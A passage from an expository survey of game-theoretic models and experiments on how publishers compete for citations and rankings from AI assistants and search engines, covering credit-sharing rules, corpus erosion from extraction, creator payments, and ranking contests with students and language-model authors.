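The rival's position changes a publisher's payoff but not which *x* is best. The payoff is highest where (1 − *x*) − 2*x* = 0, which gives *x* = 1/3, so each publisher moves to 1/3 whatever the other does. The reader gets a better page, but each publisher still gets half the credit, and its payoff is 1/9 lower than if neither had moved.

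The softmax rule gives each page a share of the credit proportional to *e*^(−β*d*), where *d* is the squared distance from the target. A larger β favours the closest page more. In this example, the publishers have an equilibrium with both pages at 0.2 when β is 1, and at about 0.56 when β is 5. The table compares the rules, with relevance measured as 1 minus the squared distance from the ideal page. The figures for winner-takes-all are averages over one cycle.

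| Rule | Where the pages end up | Relevance of the credited page | Publishers' combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Cycling between 0 and 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Linear, slope 1/2 | Both at 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | Both at 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Softmax, β = 5 | Both at 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Madmon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated two publishers with random starting pages and random questions. Under winner-takes-all, most runs never settled, and the publishers repeatedly reached pages close to the ideal and then abandoned them. Under the softmax rule with β at 5 or 10, every run settled. Readers got more relevant results on average than under winner-takes-all, but the publishers were worse off.

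However, a softmax rule can be too sharp. With β at 10, the two publishers in the example would balance at 0.71, where each gives up 0.51 to get half a citation and would do better by returning to 0. Madmon and colleagues also constructed a case with β at 5 in which two publishers cycle through four pairs of pages forever. The linear rule's slope, by contrast, cannot exceed 1/*n* with *n* publishers, because a steeper slope could give some of them a negative share of the credit. With ten publishers in the example, each would move only to 1/11, so the reader would gain very little from the competition.

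### Why the linear rule settles

These races are examples of better-response dynamics, in which one publisher at a time makes a change that raises its own payoff. The change doesn't have to be the best one available, and the publishers can move in any order. This assumes little about how publishers behave, so a proof that every such sequence ends is a strong result.

The usual way to prove that publishers eventually stop changing their pages is to find a potential function. This is a number Φ, calculated from all the pages, that changes by exactly as much as a publisher's payoff when that publisher alone changes its page. A game with such a function is called a potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 why such games settle. If publishers change their pages only for gains larger than some small amount ε, each change raises Φ by more than ε. Since Φ has an upper limit,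 the changes must end.

For the two publishers under the linear rule, Φ is the sum over both pages of −(1 − *x*)²/2 − *x*². It starts at −1 and rises to −2/3 when both pages are at 1/3. Over the same moves, the publishers' combined payoff falls from 1 to 0.78, so a rising Φ doesn't mean anyone is better off. Under winner-takes-all, this game cannot have a potential function, because ten profitable moves bring the publishers back to the pages they had before.

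Madmon and colleagues proved that the linear rule always produces a potential game in their model, and that no softmax rule does in general. Publishers under softmax may still settle, but this method cannot guarantee it.

### When the answer moves with the pages

So far the target has stayed still. But an assistant writes its answer partly from the publishers' pages, and if it credits the pages closest to that answer, a publisher who edits a page also moves the target. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, built this into the game. If *r* is a publisher's share of the credit, *x* its page and *x*₀ its original page, its payoff is

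*u* = *r* − λ·*d*(*x*, *x*₀)

Here *d* is a squared distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how costly it is to depart from the original. The answer, *y*, is a weighted average:

*y* = α·(average of the *k* pages closest to the question) + (1 − α)·*z*

The point *z* is the answer the assistant would give from its own knowledge, α is the weight it gives to the pages, and *k* is the number of pages it uses out of *n*. Each page's credit then depends on its distance from *y*. Winner-takes-all and softmax work as before, with *y* as the target. The linear rule gives each page 1/*n*, plus the slope times the difference between the other pages' average distance and its own.

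If α is 0 and *z* is the question itself, this is the earlier game with a fixed target.

A winner-takes-all rule can keep publishers changing their pages even when their original pages are identical. Dekel and colleagues describe three publishers whose original pages are at 0.5 and whose current pages are, for example, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The answer is the average of the three current pages. The first publisher moves to 0.65, halfway between the other two. The average is then also 0.65, so its page matches the answer exactly and gets all the credit. The second publisher then moves to 0.675, halfway between its rivals, and gets all the credit instead. The moves keep getting smaller, but each one wins all the credit. The question has no influence in this example. In other games of this kind, winner-takes-all leaves no equilibrium.

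Retrieval gives publishers something else to compete for. Suppose the question is at 1 and the assistant uses only the two closest of three pages. One publisher already has the ideal page at 1, and the other two start at 0. Let λ be 1, and let the credit follow a softmax rule with a very large β. The four steps below are one case of a cycle that Dekel and colleagues constructed:

1. With pages at 1, 0 and 0, the answer is at 0.5. All three pages are equally far from it, so each publisher gets a third of the credit.
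2. The second publisher moves to 0.3 and secures the second place in the answer. It gets about half the credit and has 0.41 after costs.
3. The third publisher moves to 0.6 and takes that place. It has 0.14, where before it had almost nothing.
4. The second publisher gives up and returns to 0. The third can now also return to 0 and get a third of the credit at no cost, which is better than 0.14. The pages are back where they started.

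The linear rule avoids such cycles when the assistant uses every publisher's page. Dekel and colleagues proved that the game then has a potential function with three parts, which draw each page towards *z*, the other pages and the publisher's own original. If α is 1, the part with *z* disappears, and the function doesn't depend on the question.

When all publishers have the same λ, the average of the pages at equilibrium equals the average of the originals, so competition makes the pages more alike without changing the answer. With five publishers, λ at 0.5 and the steepest possible slope, each page ends up 23% closer to the average than its original was. With two publishers, however, neither changes its page, because both pages are always equally far from their average.

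The guarantee also fails when the assistant uses only the top *k* pages, as assistants that search the web do. In Dekel and colleagues' example, three publishers have pages at 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the question is at 0.5. The assistant averages the two pages at 0.2. One of the publishers at 0.2 then moves its page to 0.4, which shifts the answer to 0.3. Its page is now slightly further from the answer, but the page at 0 is much further away, and the linear rule rewards a page for being closer than the others. After seven further moves, each profitable for the publisher making it, all three pages are back where they began.

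### Stability and usefulness in simulations

To measure how often such cycles happen, Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers in a two-dimensional space, with a random question and random original pages. At each step, one publisher that could gain from a change made the best change available from a fixed set of directions and distances. A run ended when no publisher could gain more than a millionth, or after 1,000 steps. They did 500 runs for each combination of settings, with λ at 0.5, β at 1 and the steepest linear slope.

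When the assistant used all five pages, every run settled under both the linear and softmax rules, and the softmax runs settled sooner. Almost no run settled under winner-takes-all. Giving the pages more weight in the answer did not affect whether runs settled, but fewer softmax and linear runs settled as *k*, the number of pages used, fell.

The convergence under softmax is encouraging, but with β at 1 the rule favors closer pages only mildly. Since no distance is greater than 1, the closest page can get at most about 2.7 times as much credit as the furthest. Dekel and colleagues varied β only up to 2, and their proofs of cycling concern large values of β. Madmon and colleagues provide better evidence of convergence under sharp softmax rules, since their simulations settled even with β at 20, but their target did not move.

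Dekel and colleagues measured usefulness to readers by how close the answer is to the question and how close the credited pages are to the answer. Winner-takes-all usually did better than the other two rules on both measures when the assistant used all the pages and had some knowledge of its own. The pages credited under this rule were nearly always close to the answer, because a publisher had to get very close to win anything. But when the answer came only from the five pages, winner-takes-all gave the least relevant answers. It was also consistently the worst rule for publishers, who departed furthest from their original pages under it.

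When answers were built only from publishers' pages, raising the number of pages, *k*, from one to two made the answers more relevant. Raising it further made them less relevant because the extra pages were further from the question. An operator who cares mainly about relevance would therefore tend to choose a small *k*, which is also where publishers are least likely to settle. Publishers under the softmax and linear rules preferred a larger *k*.

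Dekel and colleagues combined the two measures for readers with the publishers' payoff and looked for the best rule under every possible weighting. Winner-takes-all was best when the publishers' payoff counted for little, softmax when it counted for a lot, and the linear rule when the weights were more even.

Madmon and colleagues concluded that instability harms readers, while Dekel and colleagues found that unstable rules can serve them better. The choice of β may explain part of the disagreement. In the two-publisher table, winner-takes-all is better for readers than softmax when β is 1 but worse when β is 5, and only Madmon and colleagues tested sharp (high-β) softmax rules. An operator who finds that winner-takes-all outperforms a stable rule should try a sharper stable rule before accepting endless rewriting by publishers.

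The models also understate the effort of rewriting, because a publisher's penalty depends on how far its page is from the original, not on how many times the page has changed. Each new draft would take time that the two writers of a headphone site could have spent testing headphones. If each revision carried its own penalty, publishers might stop sooner, but those who kept going would lose more than they do in the simulations.

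### Several questions at once

All these games with movable pages have a single question, but a headphone review may answer dozens. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024) let each publisher divide a page's emphasis among several questions. A page's score for a question rises with emphasis up to a peak, *p*, beyond which the search engine treats extra emphasis as keyword stuffing. Each publisher wants to come first for as many questions as possible. If there is only one question, every publisher can give it exactly the peak emphasis. With two publishers and *m* questions, where *m* is at least 3, an equilibrium exists only if *p* is at most 1/(*m* − 1). For five questions, a quarter of the page's emphasis or less must be enough to get the top score for any one of them.

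Even where an equilibrium exists, publishers may not find it. For example, suppose two publishers compete over three questions with a peak of 1/2, starting with emphasis (0.3, 0.4, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The second publisher changes to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and wins all three questions. The first replies with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and wins two of them, and the second wins two back with (0, 0.4, 0.3). The pages now mirror the starting pair, so the same sequence can repeat forever. The publishers could have stopped if both had split their pages evenly between the same two questions, but then neither page would have covered the third.

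Search engines could stabilize this competition without giving up winner-takes-all. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, propose adding fixed dummy documents that a publisher's page has to match or beat. These work like a reserve price at an auction, and an operator could get the same effect by announcing a minimum score. Suppose two publishers compete over five questions and must give each one at least a third of the page to qualify, so neither can cover more than three. If each covers three and they overlap on one, neither can gain by changing its page. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz proved that a search engine never needs more dummy documents than there are publishers, and that with a suitable uniform threshold, publishers who always make their best response to the others will eventually stop changing their pages.

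For the operator, though, a minimum score is the kind of cutoff that Farina and Perdomo studied, and it could mean that no single policy is stable.

### What publishers know and what a point leaves out

Most of these models assume that publishers know the rule and the question. Madmon and colleagues defend this for niche subjects, where a few specialists know what their readers want. Under their linear rule, a publisher's best page is the same whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need to know anything about them. When the target is the assistant's answer, the best page usually depends on what rivals have written, and a publisher may not know who they are. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether publishers with less information would settle more easily.

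Publishers who don't know the rule for choosing sources can still look at which pages have won. According to Nachimovsky and colleagues, earlier theory shows that copying past winners is a sensible way for a publisher to limit its regret when it doesn't know what kind of page would rank highest, and people in ranking competitions do copy them. If all publishers do this, their pages may become similar even if the rule doesn't directly reward similarity.

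Treating pages as points in space lets a proof cover every profitable move without specifying how a particular edit changes the text. The simulations are less general. Most of them use two dimensions, while language models represent text in hundreds. Dekel and colleagues found that the differences between rules shrank as they added dimensions, though they suspect this may come from how they scaled distance. An average of points is also a crude model of a written answer, because a language model can use one figure from one page and leave out the rest, or detect that two pages contradict each other.

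A point also does not show whether a page is true. A review with measured noise figures and a copy with invented ones could be at the same point. These models treat any move closer to the question as an increase in relevance, so they cannot distinguish improvement from gaming. They also keep the number of publishers fixed. A headphone site that loses every contest returns to its original page and stays there without penalty, when in reality it might close.

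## Models of whether writers keep producing and keep their pages open

If a headphone site keeps losing citations, then instead of rewriting their review, its two writers could block assistants from reading the site or stop buying headphones to test. Either choice leaves assistants with less material for later answers, whatever rule they use to divide credit among sources.

### A corpus that depends on visits

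Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, treats the pages that crawlers can read as a common resource, like a fishery. Reading a page doesn't use it up, but an assistant can divert the visits that would have paid for the next one. The extraction rate, *e*, is the fraction of a page's value that the assistant keeps without sending a visit back. The assistant works like an older search engine when *e* is 0, while at 1 readers get everything from the answer and publishers get no visits.

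Each publisher has a quality, θ, between 0 and 1, and decides whether to stay open to crawlers or block them. Its income is:

- *r*(1 − *e*)θ if it stays open
- ωθ − κ if it blocks

Here *r* is what a publisher earns per unit of quality from full search traffic, ω is what it earns per unit of quality from alternatives such as subscriptions and direct licences, and κ is a fixed cost of blocking. Suppose *r* is 1, ω is 0.6, κ is 0.2 and publisher quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. If *e* is 0.7, a publisher with quality 0.9 earns 0.27 by staying open and 0.34 by blocking, so it blocks. A publisher with quality 0.5 earns 0.15 by staying open and 0.10 by blocking, so it stays open.

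Extraction damages the corpus in three ways. First, the best publishers are the earliest to leave, because the alternatives pay more for higher quality while blocking costs every publisher the same. Publishers start leaving when extraction reaches the opt-out threshold, 1 − (ω − κ)/*r*, which is 0.6 in this example. When extraction is between 0.4 and 0.6, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality than search does, but not enough to cover the blocking cost κ. At 0.7, only publishers with quality up to 2/3 remain, and the average quality of open pages falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

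The second channel is money for new work. New content appears at a rate

*n*(*e*) = π × *r*(1 − *e*) × μ(*e*)

where μ is the combined quality of the publishers who are still open and π is how much content each unit of revenue produces. With π at 1, the rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as *e* rises from 0 to 0.6, purely because there are fewer visits. At 0.7 it is only 0.067, because the best third of publishers have gone too.

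The third channel is a shift to short-lived content, such as live data and real-time feeds. Peyronnet assumes that durable reference pages are the easiest to extract from, so publishers move away from them and the corpus loses value faster. In the example, the decay rate λ is 0.02 + 0.02*e* per period.

Together, the channels determine the volume of usable content, *N*:

change in *N* = *n*(*e*) × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) − λ(*e*) × *N*

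The capacity, *K*, stands for limits such as readers' attention. The volume settles at *K*(1 − λ/*n*) if *n* is greater than λ, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. The rates *n* and λ are equal at the erosion threshold, which is about 0.765 here.

| Extraction rate | Publishers still open | Average quality | New content, *n* | Decay, λ | Volume, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 96% |
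| 0.6 | All | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 84% |
| 0.7 | Quality up to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 49% |
| 0.75 | Quality up to 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 14% |
| 0.8 | Quality up to 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.036 | Dies out |

Much of the damage comes from publishers leaving. If nobody could block, the corpus would settle at 77% of capacity when *e* is 0.7, and it would survive at any erosion rate below 0.92. If publishers could leave but never shifted to short-lived content, the erosion threshold would be about 0.82.

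### How much an assistant takes

Peyronnet compares a short-sighted operator with a patient one. The short-sighted operator maximizes the quality of its answers at each moment, which means maximizing *e* times the average quality of open pages. The patient operator maximizes the long-run average, which also depends on the volume that survives.

A short-sighted operator always raises extraction at least to the opt-out threshold, because up to that point more extraction improves its answers and drives nobody away. In the example, both short-sighted and patient operators stop at the threshold, 0.6, and the corpus survives.

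The two operators choose differently if content loses value faster, as news does. Suppose the decay rate is 0.15 + 0.1*e* and everything else stays the same. The erosion threshold drops to 0.583, which is below the point where anyone opts out. The short-sighted operator still chooses 0.6, and the corpus shrinks, eventually by about 1% per period. The patient operator chooses about 0.35 and keeps the corpus at 43% of its capacity. Every publisher stays open while the corpus shrinks, so the short-sighted operator gets no warning from departures.

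When several assistants share the web, each has less reason to hold back, because it bears the full loss from extracting less but gets only part of the benefit. Peyronnet proves that patient assistants extract more as their number grows, approaching the erosion threshold without crossing it. The proof holds only if each further unit of extraction does at least as much damage as the last, which isn't true in the example above. In Peyronnet's own example, where the erosion threshold is about 0.738, one assistant chooses an extraction rate of 0.537, two choose 0.615 and five choose 0.690. From six to seventeen assistants, the rate stays at the opt-out threshold of 0.70. With fifty it is 0.724, and the assistants' combined long-run payoff is more than 70% lower than a single assistant's.

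Short-sighted competitors do far more damage. In the first example, suppose four assistants share users equally and each keeps 0.6 of a page's value. If one raises its share to 1, the average rises only to 0.7. The average quality of open pages drops from 1/2 to 1/3, but that assistant now keeps all of each page's value, so its payoff per user rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The others have the same incentive, so all four end at 1, where publishers earn nothing from search and no new content appears.

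Peyronnet also assumes that, for a given corpus, users always prefer a more complete answer over visiting the page. Even so, the extraction rate that serves users best in the long run is no higher than the rate a single patient operator would choose. An operator that set its rate by users' satisfaction with today's answers would keep raising it past the erosion threshold, because each increase improves the answers it can give from the current pages.

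In this model, a citation helps only if it brings a visit or money. Peyronnet suggests that an assistant could commit to sending back a minimum number of visits for the pages it reads, which would lower *e* directly. Payments tied to new work would raise *n*, the rate of renewal. If they doubled *n* when *e* is 0.7, the corpus would recover from 49% to about 75% of capacity, but the best publishers would still be missing.

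### Whether publishers respond this way

The model implies that regulators would shrink the corpus by making it easier to refuse assistants. If κ is 0.1 instead of 0.2, publishers start to leave at 0.5 and the corpus disappears above about 0.64.

On August 31, 2026, Google made it easier for websites to refuse to appear in its AI search features by making its opt-out setting available to all of them. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) looked for sites that used the setting. Only a site's owner can see it, so Liu searched for sites that still ranked in Google's top ten but were no longer cited in AI Overviews. Of the about 202,000 sites in the sample, nearly 22,000 had already shown some wish to refuse AI by blocking at least one AI crawler.

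Almost no sites left after the change. A week later, at least 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites with enough data were still being cited. By mid-November, the share of sites that ranked but went uncited had not risen among large or small sites. Liu also compared citations of the same site for the same search before and after the change. Sites that blocked Google's AI training crawler were cited 1.1 percentage points more often afterwards, relative to sites that blocked nothing. One firm that announced it had opted out did disappear from the citations, which suggests the method can detect a departure.

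Extraction may still be below the opt-out threshold. Liu cites two experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks by about 40% on the searches where they appeared, and nobody in the example leaves over a loss of that size. But the example's values for ω and κ are invented, and the new setting should have made κ very small.

A better explanation may be that blocking crawlers does not stop a site from losing visits to answers built from other people's pages. Peyronnet's model omits this loss, since a publisher that blocks crawlers earns ωθ − κ however much the assistant takes from everyone else. Liu lists the continued loss of visits among several possible reasons for staying, along with the clicks that citations bring and a wish to see what others do. The data cover only eleven weeks and cannot distinguish between these reasons.

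There is better evidence that high-quality publishers are more likely to refuse AI in other ways. Liu cites Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2026) and Zhu (2026), who found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. Many of the blocked crawlers collect training data, and a site can block those without losing its place in Google's results, so the blocking shows which sites object to AI but not which would give up visits to avoid it.

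The other two channels have been tested less directly. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news sites, mainly between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and Google's launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. They found no sign that publishers were cutting newsroom hiring more than other hiring, and the editorial share of job advertisements rose. This is evidence against a rapid loss of funding for new work, but most of the study period came before AI answers were a regular part of Google's results.

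They also found that interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew about 68% more on news sites than on large shopping sites, while the number of articles did not increase. This is consistent with news sites moving towards formats that assistants cannot easily copy. The third channel also requires the content to go out of date sooner, which this finding does not show. A searchable table of noise measurements, for example, could stay useful for years.

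### Paying creators to share

In Peyronnet's model, publishers choose whether to share their content but not its quality. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), each creator *i* on a platform chooses both the quality *x*ᵢ of their content and how much of it the platform's AI may use. The AI's quality is α times the total quality shared with it. Users divide their attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to quality, and the platform pays a fraction ρ of its AI revenue to the creators who share.

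A creator gains by sharing if ρ is greater than

*x*ᵢ / (total quality of all creators + quality the AI gets from the others)

As in Peyronnet's model, the largest creators therefore have the strongest incentive to withhold their work, but here the reason is that it would strengthen a competitor for their own audience.

Suppose a magazine, a headphone site and a blogger have qualities of 5, 3 and 2, and α is 0.5. If nobody else is sharing, the magazine will share only if ρ is above 0.5, the site only if it is above 0.3, and the blogger only if it is above 0.2. The platform offers a ρ of 0.41, so the site and the blogger share. The AI then takes some of the magazine's audience even though the magazine hasn't shared. This lowers the magazine's threshold to 0.4, so it shares too. With qualities and total traffic fixed, each creator ends up with about 20% less revenue than if all three had refused.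 Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

When there are enough creators, almost any payment gets everyone to share, because each creator's contribution to the AI hardly matters. If the few clicks from a citation count as payment, this fits Liu's result better than Peyronnet's threshold does. It also means that publishers may be unhappy with the terms even when nearly all of them share.

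In Keinan and Ben-Porat's simulations, creators also produced less when the payment, ρ, was lower. A platform with a weak AI did best by paying roughly the minimum needed to make everyone share. A platform with a strong AI did better by paying more than that, because its revenue depended on creators continuing to attract users. This result assumes that people come to the platform for human work. The operator of an assistant whose users come for its answers has less reason to pay generously, at least in the short run.

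In Keinan and Ben-Porat's model, creators never stop producing. The first small improvement in quality costs almost nothing, so producing something is always profitable. With α at 5 and ρ at 0.05, the platform would keep 79% of the revenue. The corpus in Peyronnet's example would die out at that share, but these creators would keep producing, at lower quality. A headphone site has to buy the headphones before it can write anything, so stopping could become cheaper than continuing. Keinan and Ben-Porat leave creators' entry and exit to future work.

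Their payments also depend on quality, which a platform may struggle to judge when creators can use AI. Chaimanowong (2026) argues in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that a platform can solve this without detecting AI-made content. In Chaimanowong's model, creators who use AI flood some subjects and neglect others. The platform can get more valuable human work and increase its profit by returning some of its revenue to certain creators.

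### When one writer's work helps another

In the models so far, AI only takes from the people whose work it uses. But publishers also write with AI tools that draw on other publishers' pages, so each creator's effort can improve everyone's work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this effect.

Suppose two headphone reviewers each choose an effort, *x*, between 0 and 1. A reviewer's quality is *x* × (0.4 + 0.4 × the other's effort), and the assistant shares credit in proportion to quality. Each reviewer's payoff is their share of the credit minus 0.3*x*. If both make full effort, each gets half the credit and a payoff of 0.20. One of them can raise their payoff to 0.25 by cutting their effort to about 0.53. Their share falls only to 41%, because the other reviewer's work gets worse too.

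Ohayon and colleagues show that both this proportional rule and winner-takes-all can leave creators with no equilibrium. Their alternative gives each creator a fixed maximum share and awards a fraction of it equal to the creator's quality. If each reviewer can earn up to half the credit and both make a full effort, each has a quality of 0.8 and a payoff of 0.10, and neither gains by doing less. A rival's good work no longer reduces a reviewer's share and only makes the reviewer's own effort more productive. Unearned credit goes unused or to filler content.

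Ohayon and colleagues prove that this kind of rule always has an equilibrium that is best for every creator and for total quality, but there may be others. In the example, if neither reviewer makes any effort, neither has a reason to start, because full effort by one reviewer alone would earn 0.20 and cost 0.30. So the rule can keep creators producing but might not get them to start again once they have all stopped.

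The proof also assumes that other people's effort never makes one's own less valuable. This is plausible for a reviewer who uses an AI tool to compare her measurements with everyone else's, but doubtful when the assistant's answer replaces her review, as in Peyronnet's model. Ohayon and colleagues keep the number of users fixed and base their spillovers on earlier research into innovation and AI training, without measuring spillovers between publishers.

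### When AI takes the easy questions

Peyronnet cites one model with a much more hopeful result. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, considers volunteers who answer questions on a site like Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They value having the answer available, whoever writes it, and get some personal reward for writing it themselves. Each is tempted to wait for someone else to write it.

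Suppose an available answer is worth 1 to every volunteer, and the reward for writing one cancels out the part of the cost that all volunteers share. The remaining cost varies evenly from 0 to 1, and each round of waiting reduces the answer's value by 10%. A volunteer then answers if that cost is below about 0.28. Now suppose an AI trained on the site answers every question that would cost less than 0.2. The questions that remain are harder, so someone else is less likely to answer them. This makes waiting less attractive, and a volunteer now answers if the cost is below about 0.38.

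Together, the AI and the volunteers now cover more than the volunteers did alone, and Gans proves that the overall value of the answers rises. But the range the volunteers cover has narrowed from 0.28 to 0.18, and if the AI improves enough, they may stop answering. In the model, that does no harm, because the AI can answer everything they would have answered.

This result depends on why people write. The volunteers in Gans's model lose nothing when a reader gets an answer from the AI, but the headphone site loses a commission. Gans acknowledges that a forum funded by advertising could lose so much revenue that it closes, and that people may contribute less if they resent giving free training data to AI companies. Paying contributors would help less than one might expect, because each person has more reason to wait for someone else to answer when payment makes others more likely to do so.

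The model also assumes that once the AI can answer a question, its answer stays good. That may be true of a question about sorting a list, but advice on which headphones to buy goes out of date whenever a new pair is released, and someone has to test that pair before an assistant can give useful advice about it.

Some evidence from forums supports Gans. He cites del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023), who estimated that ChatGPT's launch reduced questions on Stack Overflow by 16%, and Gallea (2023), who found that the remaining questions were more complex on average. Liu cites Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), who found that AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities that the Overviews can cite. People on Reddit mostly post without expecting to be paid for visits, so that increase is weak evidence of whether a commercial reviewer would keep working.

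## Experiments in which authors compete over many rounds

Researchers can test the theory against people's behaviour by having them write texts that compete for a high ranking and revise them over several rounds. A group at the Technion, a university in Israel, has published a series of these experiments since 2017. Later simulations replaced the human authors with language models.

### Students who could not see the rule

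In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues recruited 52 students from an information retrieval course. Each student wrote plain texts of up to 150 words for three searches, such as "used car parts" or "cheap internet", and competed against four or five others in each. Everyone competing for a search began with the same example of a relevant text. The contest lasted eight rounds, and from the second round on, students saw how the previous round's texts had ranked.

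First place earned two thirds of a bonus point towards the exam, and every other place earned a third. Many students hardly revised their documents under this scheme, so from the fifth round Raifer and colleagues gave a full point for first place and nothing for places below third.

The students did not know the ranking formula, which was machine-learned and used 25 features, including how often the search words appeared and how varied the vocabulary was. They could copy parts of other texts, but an exact duplicate went to the bottom of the ranking. Human annotators checked for keyword stuffing, and the ranker demoted some of the texts they flagged.

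All but two students won at least once, and most never held first place for more than three rounds in a row. To see how losers became winners, Raifer and colleagues followed texts that had lost at least four consecutive rounds before winning. Whether these texts began with more search words than the current winner or fewer, they moved towards the winner's level. Other features followed the same pattern. A program that had no information about the ranking rule could use such changes to predict whether each earlier loser would win next, with 88% accuracy. Always predicting another loss would have been right 75% of the time.

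This suggests copying, but the comparison includes only texts that eventually won. The ranker would have picked texts with the features it favoured even if their authors had never looked at a rival's work.

The share of relevant texts fell during the contest, partly because of copying and partly because of a rule meant to encourage variety. From the second round, the ranker also rewarded texts for differing from the initial example, and students responded by adding noise and irrelevant information, which made the texts less useful.

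### Why copying the winner makes sense

Suppose three headphone reviews differ only in how many noise measurements they give (4, 12 and 18), and the one with 12 ranks first. The reviewers don't know the ranking rule, but they assume that a review's score rises up to some ideal number of measurements and then falls. The ideal must then be between 5 and 17. The reviewer with 4 has no reason to remove any, and the reviewer with 18 has no reason to add any, so both should move towards 12. The winner should change nothing, because 12 may already be ideal and revising takes effort.

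Raifer and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about regret, the difference between what an author earned and what she could have earned if she had known the ranking rule. An author minimizes her worst possible regret by making the smallest change that might reach the ideal. For a loser, that means moving closer to the last winner. The real ranker did not have a single ideal value for each feature, but the students could not have known that.

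Publishing the rule might not make the texts more varied, since every author could then write the ideal text directly. But when the rule is secret, authors may also copy features of the winning text that did not help it win.

### Steering a group of authors

Goren and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, tested this in five-round contests with 100 students. Two students competed in each contest, and the other players' texts were replayed from the 2017 contest. In some contests, the researchers put a text of their own first in every ranking, regardless of the score it deserved.

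For the search "barbados", one planted text gave only the island's size and the rock it is made of. Across all searches, the short planted texts averaged about 30 words, and the students' texts shrank sharply over the first four rounds. Another planted text was about pirates with links to Barbados, although the search was meant to find the island's history. When the top text was off topic in this way, students wrote far less relevant material than in the comparison contests.

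A third text replaced "Barbados" with "Bimshire", a nickname for the island, so that it contained none of the search words. The students knew that search engines rank texts higher for containing those words, and the real ranker did so too. They removed the words anyway, while students in the comparison contests added more. The way the ranker scored texts cannot explain this change, so it is better evidence of copying than the 2017 contest.

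In the last round or two, students partly reversed the copying. They began to put the search words back, and the shortened texts grew slightly. Some of the texts without search words had probably dropped in the ranking, and nobody could overtake the planted text. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the students would have undone the whole change.

Goren and Tennenholtz also steered the students without planting a text. They changed the ranking rule to favour texts whose vocabulary resembled that of five documents on one subtopic, such as the flag of Barbados. The students could not see those documents, but their wording moved towards the subtopic even more than when a planted text covered it. However, annotators found a clear difference between the texts' relevance to the favoured subtopic and to another one only in the contests with planted texts.

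Search engines have no obvious reason to do this deliberately. Goren and Tennenholtz worry more that copying could spread a ranking rule's accidental biases through a whole collection, and that publishers could get a page to the top to influence their rivals. Similarly, if an assistant usually cites one headphone review, other reviewers could copy that review's irrelevant features along with its useful ones.

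### Several searches at once

Alongside their theory of pages that serve several queries, Nachimovsky and Raiber ran ten-round contests in which 84 students each wrote one text for three versions of the same search. The bonus depended on the text's median rank across the three versions. Some students competed under a ranker based on measured features, as in 2017, and others under a neural ranker built on BERT, an early language model.

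Losing texts again became more like the winning ones. The winners' features also changed, whereas in 2017 they had stayed fairly steady. This is consistent with the theory that competition over several queries may have no equilibrium, but a simpler explanation is that students who had won one search kept changing their texts to win the other two.

About two thirds of the texts that won any search won all three under the feature-based ranker, compared with fewer than one in ten under the neural ranker. The texts also became longer and their vocabulary more varied, whereas competition over a single search in 2017 had made vocabulary more repetitive. Assistants rewrite a question in several ways before searching, so they may also encourage broader pages than competition over a single search does.

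In half of the contests, students could use generative AI tools. Nachimovsky and Raiber collected 44 of their prompts, and 24 included a winning text from the previous round, so students were still learning from winners but had a model do the rewriting. At least four of five annotators found 71% of the texts valid in contests that allowed the tools, compared with 61% in contests that didn't.

### Language models as authors

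Testing each new ranking rule with students would require another class. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) argue for simulation because a fixed collection of documents cannot show how authors respond to a ranking. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which language models revise texts after seeing earlier rankings.

The researchers compared the simulation with a contest in *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), where groups of four students competed for seven rounds. The simulated authors faced the same ranking rule for 30 rounds. Each was a copy of Llama 3.1, a small open model, with a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

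The models reproduced the students' main strategy. Successive winners became more alike, as did the top two texts in each round. The models' texts were also more alike overall than the students', but the difference in outright copying was small. After seven rounds, an average of 3.8 of the four student texts were unique, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for the models, depending on the prompt. *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025), which presents a successor to the simulator, also reports that language models reduced diversity more than people did.

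The simulation was less realistic about who wins. The best student in each group won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds, while the best model won only 1.4 times an equal share. If every round were decided by chance, the figures would be about 1.8 over the students' seven rounds and 1.4 over the models' thirty. Some students were evidently better or keener than their rivals, but the models' wins look much like luck. Such a simulation cannot show whether a rule rewards the more capable author, because its authors hardly differ in ability.

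Annotators also rated the models' winning texts higher for quality than the students' (2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, against about 2.1), but slightly lower for relevance. In a version with five authors, the quality of the models' texts fell slightly over 30 rounds. Telling the models not to copy produced more unique texts, but the top texts were mostly less relevant and of lower quality.

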